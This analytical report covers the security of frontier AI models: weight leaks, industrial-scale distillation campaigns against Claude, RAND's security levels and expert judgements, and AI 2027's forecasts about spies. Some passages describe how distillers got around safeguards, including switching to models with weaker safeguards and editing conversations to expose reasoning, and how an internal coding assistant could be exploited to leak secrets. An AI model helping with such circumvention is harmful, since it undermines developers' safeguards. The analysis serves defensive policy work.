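### The record for weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND's 2024 study counted one or two leaks of leading models. Both can be true because someone can leak a model without stealing it from the developer's servers.

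Meta's LLaMA is the clearest example of a leak. In February 2023, Meta began giving the model's weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta had sent copies to many people outside the company, so the leak didn't show that anyone could break into its systems. A company following even RAND's third security level would not have distributed copies so widely.

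Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The compressed version still worked well, which supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief doesn't need the full file.

A breach at NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-generation services, looks more like ordinary theft. In October 2022 the company confirmed that someone had broken into its code repositories, and files that circulated online afterwards included its image models. Those models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, which was already public, so the case provides little evidence about how well a frontier developer protects its best model. It does show that "no confirmed theft" is true only if theft is defined fairly narrowly, for example as theft of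 a leading model from its developer.

No confirmed theft of that kind appears to have become public since December 2025 either. The recorded cases involving leading models are therefore all of copies that their developers had knowingly given to outsiders. The recorded cases involving code and documents include a criminal conviction, a confirmed intrusion and two accidents at one company within a week.

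### Why some losses never become public

This difference might mean weights are safer, since they are larger and companies have concentrated on protecting them. But the public cases are a very uneven sample of the thefts and leaks that have happened.

Employee theft is relatively likely to come to light because the company knows who left, can examine that person's laptop and accounts, and can sue. AI companies are also suing more often. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers attribute this to competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI. The increase could therefore come from more theft or just from more willingness to sue. Some suits may also be attempts to scare off a competitor or discourage staff from leaving, as OpenAI says of Apple's suit.

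Accidental leaks are discovered even more reliably, because the material is already public when somebody finds it. But a state that steals a training method has every reason to keep the theft secret. It won't advertise to investors, as Ding did, and the victim may never notice.

Even a company that notices a theft may not disclose it, because companies have more reason to publicise the attacks they stop than the ones that succeed. OpenAI kept the forum breach from the public for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it. In October 2024 it disclosed a failed attack in which a group it suspected of being based in China sent malicious emails to its employees. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails.

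The absence of public cases of weight theft proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that states had stolen three leading models and that each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public. There would be a 51% chance that the public had heard of none of them. If each theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, that chance would be under 1%. The 20% figure is a guess, but the lack of public cases would be reassuring only if the true figure were much higher.

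Theft of methods is probably even less likely to be discovered, because methods are easier to take without leaving a trace. A company that knows a former employee took its code may still be unable to show what the new employer did with it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden argues in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that, without deep access to the other company's systems and development history, nobody may be able to tell whether stolen code contributed to a model.

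Courts don't readily grant that access. xAI's lawyers argued that they couldn't have evidence of OpenAI's role until discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Lin dismissed the case before discovery because xAI's allegations were insufficient. Such dismissals protect companies from having to open their research to any suspicious competitor. But a company that did receive stolen methods may never have to disclose them if it left no evidence outside its own systems.

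## Capability that spreads through outputs, data and unreleased checkpoints

A competitor can get some of a model's abilities by becoming a customer, collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. It can also get abilities from training data and unreleased checkpoints that leave the company. The security levels built for weights protect some of these assets much better than others.

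### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing software. It first collects thousands of prompts about broken programs and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and throws out the bad ones, for example by running each repaired program to see whether it works. It then trains its own model, the student, on the rest. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to lower

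loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. With enough good examples, the student learns to answer similar prompts in a similar way, including ones it has never seen.

A teacher model can also write new training tasks or grade the student model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gave DeepSeek a scoring system for reinforcement learning. A grade can be a single number, so hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent this use.

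Distillation doesn't need a break-in, because it uses the answers the company sells. AI companies also routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's complaint is about customers who use false identities, break its terms of service and get around its ban on commercial access from China.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

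Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies and reports much larger numbers. The table gives Anthropic's counts from both statements.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Targeted coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Targeted coding, tool use and vision |
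| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Collected reasoning and used Claude as a grader |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges |
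| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning and had Claude clean it up |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and collected reasoning |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

These numbers don't measure how many examples the companies trained on. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. Some of the growth since February may come from better detection.

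OpenAI has made similar complaints. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). The advisory accuses six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic's statements don't mention. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

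The agencies could have been more careful in their advisory. They say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on outputs taken from several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the only attempt to extract data from Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may know about other attempts, but they don't give their evidence.

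Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. DeepSeek's researchers had already responded to a narrower accusation, telling referees for the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model's web data might have contained AI-written text. Their response doesn't address the 2026 accusations about Claude.

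Fortune (2026) described the February accusation as part of a debate over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. American developers have also trained on work without its authors' consent, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. That history affects how fair the complaint is, but it isn't evidence about whether capabilities are spreading.

### How much ability transfers

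The best public measurement of distillation comes from DeepSeek's R1 paper, in which the company distilled its own model. It trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model then scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the same open model instead worked far less well, producing a score of only 47%.

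In an earlier study, from 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, with much less impressive results. Human raters liked the models' answers, but tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge and had improved little on tasks the training examples didn't cover.

The two findings are compatible. DeepSeek's student started from a stronger base model and learned from worked solutions in a subject where answers are easy to check. A student that already has most of the relevant knowledge can learn to use it from relatively few examples, but a weak student can't make up for missing pre-training with a set of chat transcripts.

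Neither experiment measures what the companies gained from Claude. Anthropic says its research found significant improvements in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the examples contain little about either, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. Claude's safeguards don't transfer to the distilled model. If Anthropic is right, distillation can give someone much of what RAND feared they would get by stealing weights.

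Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests very roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens, or about 1% of the tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Distilled text therefore can't replace pre-training, and it doesn't explain how Moonshot kept a very large training run stable.

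But 150 billion tokens would be an enormous amount for post-training, and Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have increasingly come from post-training. I think distillation probably explains a significant part of how Chinese models keep up in coding and reasoning, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it "the core" of these companies' strategy.

### What the weight levels do about outputs

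RAND limited its 2024 study to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. The 38 attacks it lists include distillation and a related attack called model extraction, in which someone works out the weights from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models this way, although RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible the attack was. The study excludes misuse of legitimate APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software queries a model. A customer who trains a rival model on the answers is both mimicking the model, which the study covers, and misusing the API, which it does not.

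The levels contain only a few relevant measures. WSL3 limits the number of queries from one set of credentials and requires monitoring for malicious queries. WSL4 adds "output reconstruction", which alters answers before users receive them. WSL5 makes every answer take the same time, which hides clues about the model's inner workings but does not change the text that someone could use to distill the model. RAND describes such AI-specific measures as less reliable than most of its other measures.

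A limit per account would have made little difference in these campaigns. The 16 million exchanges in February averaged about 670 per account in total. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. A programmer running several AI agents could easily make hundreds a day. With a limit of 150 a day, the campaign would have needed about 20,000 accounts, and Anthropic had already found a single reseller network running more than that.

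A public service can't operate under the tight caps on outgoing data that protect weights. RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour would allow about 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each hour, shared among all the company's customers. A company could therefore reach WSL5, with its weights on servers that nobody can copy from, and still sell a competitor the outputs it needs to distill the model.

### Defences and their cost to users

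Many distillation prompts look innocent on their own, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one request. It tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It also shares information with other developers and cloud companies.

Even an accurate detector will flag many innocent customers if distillers are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and the detector catches 95% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers, so about 91% of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. A company can reduce that share by combining several signals, but then it will miss more distillers.

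The harm from a mistake depends on what happens to the flagged accounts. Anthropic may ask their owners to prove their identity and ban those who don't. The check is a nuisance for most people and a more serious problem for someone with a good reason to stay anonymous, but the owners at least know what has happened.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that those answers are less useful for training. An ordinary customer flagged by mistake might then get worse code or a misleading analysis without being told. Other customers would have less reason to trust their answers too. Openly blocking requests seems much better, even if distillers then learn that the company has noticed them.

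Other defences affect every customer. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes transcripts less useful for training but also makes it harder for users to see where an answer went wrong. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that precede Claude's reasoning. This blocks a common way of exposing that reasoning, but it also gives honest developers less freedom to correct or shorten a long conversation.

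One company's defences can send distillers to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, ran into its safeguards, and then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Developers therefore depend partly on each other's security, but a company that tightens its own may just lose customers to a competitor that hasn't.

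Training on purchased transcripts is even harder to stop, because the company doing it may never contact the original developer. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models to students, programmers and businesses in China for as much as 70 to 90% below the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell logs of their customers' conversations. This market would keep producing training data even if AI companies stopped opening fraudulent accounts.

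Uren doubts that the US government can do much about it. In April, the government promised to share information, develop best practices and explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable. In June, it considered adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

The most reliable defence against distillation is not to sell access to the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But the company gives up most of what it could earn from these models, and ordinary users can't benefit from them.

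### Training data

RAND points out that developers don't fully control their training data. That is a good reason not to spend much on guarding a copy of the public web, but it doesn't apply to data that a developer paid experts to write or generated with its own models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count data-curation methods as insights but exclude raw datasets, and some valuable data is not clearly either. The table shows how this distinction applies to several kinds of data. The entries marked "apparently" and "partly" are interpretations, because the study doesn't discuss every case.

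| Asset | Can an outsider easily get it elsewhere? | Does the 2026 definition of an insight cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | Mostly | No |
| The method for filtering it | Only if someone publishes or rediscovers it | Yes |
| The filtered dataset | Not without the method or a similar one | Apparently not |
| Examples written by experts | Only by paying for similar work | Apparently not |
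| Synthetic data from the developer's own model | Only partly, by querying the model | The method, but apparently not the data |
| Training environments | Only by building or buying similar ones | Partly: scoring methods and code, but perhaps not the tasks |

The strangest omission is the filtered dataset, which neither framework specifically protects beyond general access control. A company might keep its filtering code at ISL4 but leave the filtered text in a less protected data store, and a thief who has the text doesn't need the code. If better data is worth more than better training recipes, as Patel and Han found in small models, the text could be more valuable than the code.

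The measures that protect weights should also protect a pre-training dataset well. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take up nearly 60 terabytes, almost 40 times as much as Kimi K3's weights. Training software needs the whole dataset, but researchers can usually work with samples and statistics. A company could therefore keep the dataset in one place, give staff a narrow interface to it and limit how fast data can leave. The security levels for weights don't require this, but a company that has already built such a system for its weights could extend it to the data.

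Post-training data is much harder to protect this way because it is small. Suppose a developer pays experts $200 per problem for 20,000 difficult problems with worked solutions. The collection costs $4 million, but at five kilobytes per problem it takes up only 100 megabytes and would fit on a phone. The people who write, check and use the problems also have to read them.

The campaigns against Claude suggest that competitors badly want this kind of data. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, while Xiaomi had it reconstruct programmers' working environments from saved sessions. Xiaomi may have launched a free trial of its own model to collect users' sessions for this purpose. As models get better at producing such data, buyers can replace some expert-written collections more cheaply, so those collections are worth guarding for less time.

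Synthetic data from an unreleased model needs more care because anyone who steals it could use it to copy some of the model's abilities. If a developer uses its best internal model to write a million worked solutions, the resulting file is also a distillation dataset. The developer might still classify the file as training data and protect it less than the model.

### Checkpoints and internal models

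Checkpoints are weights, so security levels built for weights should protect them much better than they protect outputs or data. RAND had in mind model training, research on large trained models, internal use and services for customers. The laws that refer to unreleased weights also fit checkpoints. In practice, much of the protection depends on when a company raises its security.

RAND's levels apply to weights that someone considers critical to secure, and under company frameworks that judgment usually depends on what the model can do. But a company can't fully test a model before it exists. Suppose a model learns to give serious help with hacking two months into a three-month training run, and the company tests for this only at the end. The checkpoints from the last month would have had the dangerous ability while the company was still protecting them as if they didn't.

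Regular testing during the run would shorten this gap. A safer approach is to predict what the model might be able to do and secure the training cluster accordingly before the run starts, because nobody can rebuild a data centre mid-run. RAND suggests companies might apply its measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

An unfinished model may be especially useful to a thief. Checkpoints from before safety training have few of the finished model's refusals, so the thief has less to remove. Full training checkpoints also include the optimizer state, which someone with enough chips could use to continue training.

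A company that saved one checkpoint a day would have about 90 after three months, and researchers might make more copies for experiments. RAND warns about leftover checkpoints and temporary copies that the security team has forgotten or never knew about. WSL2 still lets researchers make copies that nobody tracks individually, provided that each meets the same requirements and the company searches its network for violations. WSL3 requires copies to be centrally managed. The rules give research copies the same protection as the finished model, but that protection depends on the company finding all of them.

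Small experimental models are a more definite gap. Developers use them to test methods they plan to use in large models. A thief could examine an experimental model's architecture and compare its performance with that of earlier versions, which might show that a new idea works. RAND said its research environment did not focus on work with smaller models, which is understandable because they can't do much harm. But protecting models only according to their capabilities would leave the methods they reveal underprotected.

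The gap between internal and public models makes theft more valuable. Companies spend months testing and refining a model before they release it, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a rival has to steal it during those months to reach the frontier rather than just follow it closely. The article also notes that Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with RAND's second security level, which doesn't address insiders. Google said this in the model card, which describes the finished model, so the claim doesn't show how well Google had protected earlier checkpoints.

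Keeping a model internal doesn't fully prevent distillation either, because access to a model can leak without its weights. According to AI Frontiers, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Depending on what that access allowed, someone who found it might have been able to collect the models' answers for distillation.

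## Expert judgements and forecasts about the theft of insights

Nobody has counted how often outsiders steal AI research, and the public cases are too few and uneven to give a rate. A company deciding how to protect its algorithmic insights therefore has to rely partly on expert judgement. For a 2026 study, RAND asked security specialists how attackers might obtain insights. More than a year earlier, the AI 2027 project had made numerical forecasts with dates for the same problem.

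### How RAND gathered its judgements

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists. Ten came to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten filled in worksheets in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for about 45 minutes each.

Experts filled in worksheets, marking yes or no for whether each class of attacker could use a given route to an insight and whether a given defence would help. The researchers added up the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the two sets of results to get "gap scores". For example, if a route scored 4 for a criminal group but the draft defences for the third level scored only 2 against it, the gap would suggest that the third level was too weak. The researchers used the gaps to adjust all five insight levels, then asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry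 body, to comment on the draft.

They ended up with 44 attack routes in nine categories, of which 38 carry over from the work on weights.

| Category | Routes | New for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | None |
| Misusing existing credentials | 3 | None |
| Breaking access controls | 2 | None |
| Going around access controls | 2 | None |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | Poisoned training data that later makes a model leak insights |
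| Human intelligence | 7 | Former employees; drawing insights out of staff in conversation |
| Surveillance and access to networks | 9 | Watching or listening from outside; recording devices inside |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chains | 4 | None |

Five of the six new routes involve seeing, hearing or remembering something. None of these would get a thief a terabyte of weights, although an overheard password might help with a larger operation. But what a thief sees or hears may be enough to steal a short insight.

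One of the new routes has since featured in a criminal case. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has not been convicted. Prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage or said whether he was working for a government, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

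### People and careless defenders

The participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious kind of threat. It includes bribery, extortion and elicitation, in which someone steers an ordinary-seeming conversation towards the information they want. AI researchers are used to discussing their work with outsiders and may not know which details their employer, or former employer, considers secret. Software that blocks suspicious downloads can do little to stop these methods.

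AI companies seem to share the concern about spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and others were recruiting from US intelligence agencies.

The experts also thought several routes were open even to RAND's weakest class of attacker, one person with up to $1,000 and a few days: exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff into giving access, and tampering with software the company uses. These routes work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs because it requires physical access or connections with manufacturers.

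Two incidents since the workshop provide a small check on these ratings. Anthropic's draft announcement leaked through bad configuration and the Mercor breach came through compromised software, which are two of these routes. Neither incident is known to have given anyone a training method, so they are better evidence that the routes are open than that valuable insights leak through them.

Participants from AI companies were also worried about their companies' own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might suggest code based on one team's secret method to someone on another team who isn't allowed to open the original file. This can happen without an attacker, but an employee who wanted to steal the method could also exploit the assistant to get it.

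### What makes an insight easy to leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how easily an insight gets out:

- **Size and complexity.** One person can remember a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** An insight is more exposed if many people need it to do their jobs.
- **Medium.** A thief needs different methods to get at source code, a slide presentation and something a researcher has never written down.
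- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some insights from how a model behaves, how fast it answers or what its developer publishes.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on how long it stays useful and how well it works with other models, hardware and tasks.

The table applies the first four properties to some examples. The entries are rough judgements, not RAND's ratings.

| Insight | Size | Who needs it | Where it exists | Visible from outside? |
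|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of training models to reason at length | A sentence | Much of the company | Documents, conversations, the product | Yes, once the product is out |
| A change that keeps large training runs stable | A few lines | The training team | Code and people's heads | Hardly at all |
| A method for filtering training data | Code and many small decisions | The data team, perhaps suppliers | Code, documents, samples of data | Only indirectly |
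| A complete training system | Tens of thousands of lines | Many engineers | Code repositories and data centres | Partly, through cost and speed |

Of these, the stability trick is probably the best candidate for expensive protection, but it is small enough for anyone on the training team to remember, so the company can't protect it just by restricting access to the code.

Because the same insight often exists in several forms, RAND's researchers don't assign particular defences to particular kinds of insight.

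They see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. With weights there is some connection, because more capable models have often been larger and therefore slower to copy, but insights lack this accidental protection. More valuable insights may even be harder to defend, since a technique that improves every model has to reach every team that trains one, and a simple technique is easier both to adopt and to steal.

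This finding is plausible, but it rests on examples such as the transformer. The researchers didn't score a sample of insights for value and ease of defence. Some valuable insights are surely hard to steal, such as the detailed engineering that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together. Even so, a company can't assume that its most valuable secrets are well protected.

### How far to trust the ratings

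The panel had a lot of security expertise, including four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence attacks and three in hardware security. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, and one in AI safety. A security specialist can judge whether an intruder could get into a chat channel, but an AI researcher is better placed to judge whether the messages there would help anyone train a model.

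Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical defences, such as soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding, were worth the cost, but most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. A panel with a different mix of backgrounds might have produced different security levels.

The yes-or-no format also loses information. If all 20 experts think a route has a 60% chance of working, they might all answer "feasible", which would give it the highest score. If 12 are certain it would work and eight are certain it wouldn't, the average estimate is still 60%, but the route would score only about 3 out of 5. The scores therefore partly measure agreement among the experts. With 20 answers, one expert changing their mind moves the share of "feasible" answers by five percentage points, so small differences between routes mean very little.

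Readers can't check those differences because the RAND report doesn't include the full scores. Its chapter on attack routes refers readers to an appendix for them, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, and the list of tables doesn't include one for the scores. The same chapter describes the ratings as running from 1 to 5, without repeating that the experts had answered yes or no.

The report's summary describes human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, but this can't be equally true of all seven human routes. One of them is training an agent and getting them hired into a sensitive job, which the report describes as costly. An amateur with $1,000 is unlikely to manage it. The missing scores would show how much feasibility varies by route and attacker.

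The study also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against AI companies. It cites real incidents for many of the routes, and occasionally a success rate from elsewhere. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, for example, hired testers saw sensitive information in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. The experiment doesn't show how often anyone tries this at an AI company, or how often they would see something worth stealing.

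The gap scores have a similar limitation. They compare experts' opinions of attacks with experts' opinions of defences, so they can show that a draft level looked inconsistent to the panel, but not that the final version works.

The study is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a ranking of risks. Its authors acknowledge that the list has gaps. It has no separate entry for distillation, which RAND's 2024 list included, although its entry on model extraction partly covers the topic.

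### AI 2027's test for secrets

Romeo Dean's security forecast for AI 2027, written in April 2025, defines security levels by the thefts a company could prevent. For weights, a company reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing a frontier model within two months.

For algorithmic secrets, Dean imagined ranking everything a company had learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, or around 1,750 words. The company reaches a given security level if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of that text to an attacker of the matching class.

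The test has some advantages over a list of measures. It treats a stolen file and an overheard conversation alike, and it gives a clear standard for success. A company could install every recommended tool and still fail the test because its researchers talk too freely.

But the test would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to rank the month's discoveries, and that ranking would itself be valuable to a spy. Counting kilobytes is also a crude way to measure a loss. A thief who learned in one sentence which of five expensive approaches had worked might gain more than one who copied a page of settings, but only the second theft would make the company fail the test. Because the test covers only the past month, a company could also pass while losing an older recipe that was still valuable.

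Dean expected secrets to be less secure than weights until late 2027. The table gives the forecast for the leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain. "Privileged access" means authorized access to more than a tenth of the 20 most valuable kilobytes from the past 30 days. "Compromised" people are those actively leaking to China, willingly or under pressure.

| Date | Weight level | Secrets level | People with privileged access | Compromised |
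|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 0 |

The rapid improvement in 2027 depends on other events in the scenario. China steals the weights of the leading American model early that year, which prompts the US government to help with security. AI also takes over much of the research, so the company can remove most of its staff from sensitive work. Without that automation, cutting access from 2,000 people to 300 in four months would probably cripple the company.

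The forecast is slightly inconsistent about when secrets would reach level five. Its table gives December 2027, but its text gives 2028, after another three to six months of work.

### Why a transfer cap can't protect a secret

Dean wrote that a thief needs around a million times less bandwidth for secrets than for weights, and compared one kilobyte with two terabytes. The real ratio between those amounts is two billion:

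2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes = 2,000,000,000

This mistake understates Dean's case. If a company limited how fast data could leave its network so that copying a two-terabyte model would take 60 days, the limit would be about 386 kilobytes a second. At that rate, one kilobyte would get out in about three milliseconds.

RAND's example of a much tighter cap, 400 kilobytes an hour, would delay the same kilobyte by nine seconds. To delay it for two months, the company would have to let out only one byte every 86 minutes, and nobody could work on a system that slow.

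A company can still inspect the data leaving its network, and small amounts are easier to inspect than large ones. But a person or program then has to recognise a valuable secret in an ordinary message. Weights are so large that the volume of outgoing data alone can show that something is wrong.

### How many people can share a secret

Dean assumed that about 0.5% of people with privileged access were compromised in 2024, rising to 1% in 2026. For comparison, he cited the rough share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. This is a loose precedent because it includes only spies who were eventually identified and depends on who counts as important. David Greenglass, one of the best-known spies, was a machinist and might not be included in the 1,000.

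The calculation Nevo applied to weights also gives the chance of at least one compromised person among n people, if each has an independent probability p:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for Dean's two rates and for a much lower one.

| People with access | 0.1% each | 0.5% each | 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

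If each person has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, cutting the group from 200 people to 100 reduces the risk of at least one spy from 63% to 39%. Dean's test requires 95% confidence that there are none, so 39% is still far above the 5% limit. Only about ten people could share the secrets within that limit. For 100 people to share them, each person's probability would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Dean's forecast of no spies among 100 people therefore assumes either exceptionally good vetting or some luck.

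Some documents have to reach more people than that. Each of Anthropic's unredacted risk reports goes to 200 or more employees. If each employee had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromised reader would be at least 63%, which is a good reason to keep training recipes out of the reports.

People's chances of being spies aren't actually independent. A spy might recruit friends, or one weak vetting process might let several spies through. Spies would then cluster, so a group would be somewhat less likely to contain a spy than the formula suggests. A group that did contain one would be more likely to contain several.

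Dividing 200 people into small teams with separate secrets would reduce what a spy could take, but the chance of a spy somewhere in the company would still be 63%. If no team had more than one kilobyte of the top ten, a single spy confined to one team's secrets couldn't make the company fail Dean's test.

### What the polls asked

Dean based several of these estimates partly on two polls of attendees at AI security events. Twenty-seven people answered the first, at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, and about ten took part in the second, at an online session in January 2025.

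| Statement | Result | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 78% agreed, 7% disagreed | 27 |
| No company will reach the top level for weights without strong legal pressure or incentives and US government help | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed | 27 |
| As its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, the government could get a whole AI project to the top level in under six months | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed | 27 |
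| A US government project with 200 top researchers would include a spy or coerced person, despite efforts to avoid it | 51% chance | About 10 |
| The same, for a Chinese government project | 32% chance | About 10 |
| The US government would learn within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights in 2027 | 47% chance | 10 |

Most of the questions were about weights or general security. The questions about spies are the most relevant to secrets, but respondents weren't asked how secure a company's secrets were, so the forecast's security levels for secrets are mostly Dean's own estimates.

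The 51% figure corresponds to about a 0.36% chance of compromise per person, fairly close to Dean's 0.5%. But Dean used this poll to support the forecast, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation. The sample is also very small, and the ten people polled were at a security event, so they are probably more worried about spies than most.

The last answer in the table may matter most for algorithmic secrets. Experts gave only even odds that the government would quickly notice the theft of a file measured in terabytes, so they would presumably give much lower odds for a secret that fits in a few paragraphs.

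### How the dated predictions have fared

By December 2026, the forecast's first three dates have arrived, but outsiders still can't check most of its numbers because AI companies don't publish how many people know their best secrets, and the companies probably don't know how many of those people are spies. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted on quantitative measures. It didn't grade the security levels or the estimates of staff and spies.

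If security progress slowed by the same proportion, the level that Dean expected in December 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029. It might not slow by that proportion, because security also depends on budgets, construction and government decisions. But slower AI progress would give companies more time to prepare.

Some of the surrounding assumptions are easier to check. Dean thought China would stay about six months behind the United States until it stole the leading model. In June 2026, the two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness* put Chinese models three to six months behind, so his estimate was reasonable but perhaps slightly too long. The scenario's estimate of the gap among American companies was further off. It had competitors trailing the leader by three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project later put the lead at zero to two months. A secret that gives its owner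 an advantage over American competitors may therefore last less time than the scenario implied.

Dean also suggested that, when he wrote, Google might already have reached the third security level for weights, but in its description of Gemini 2.5, Google claimed only alignment with the second level.

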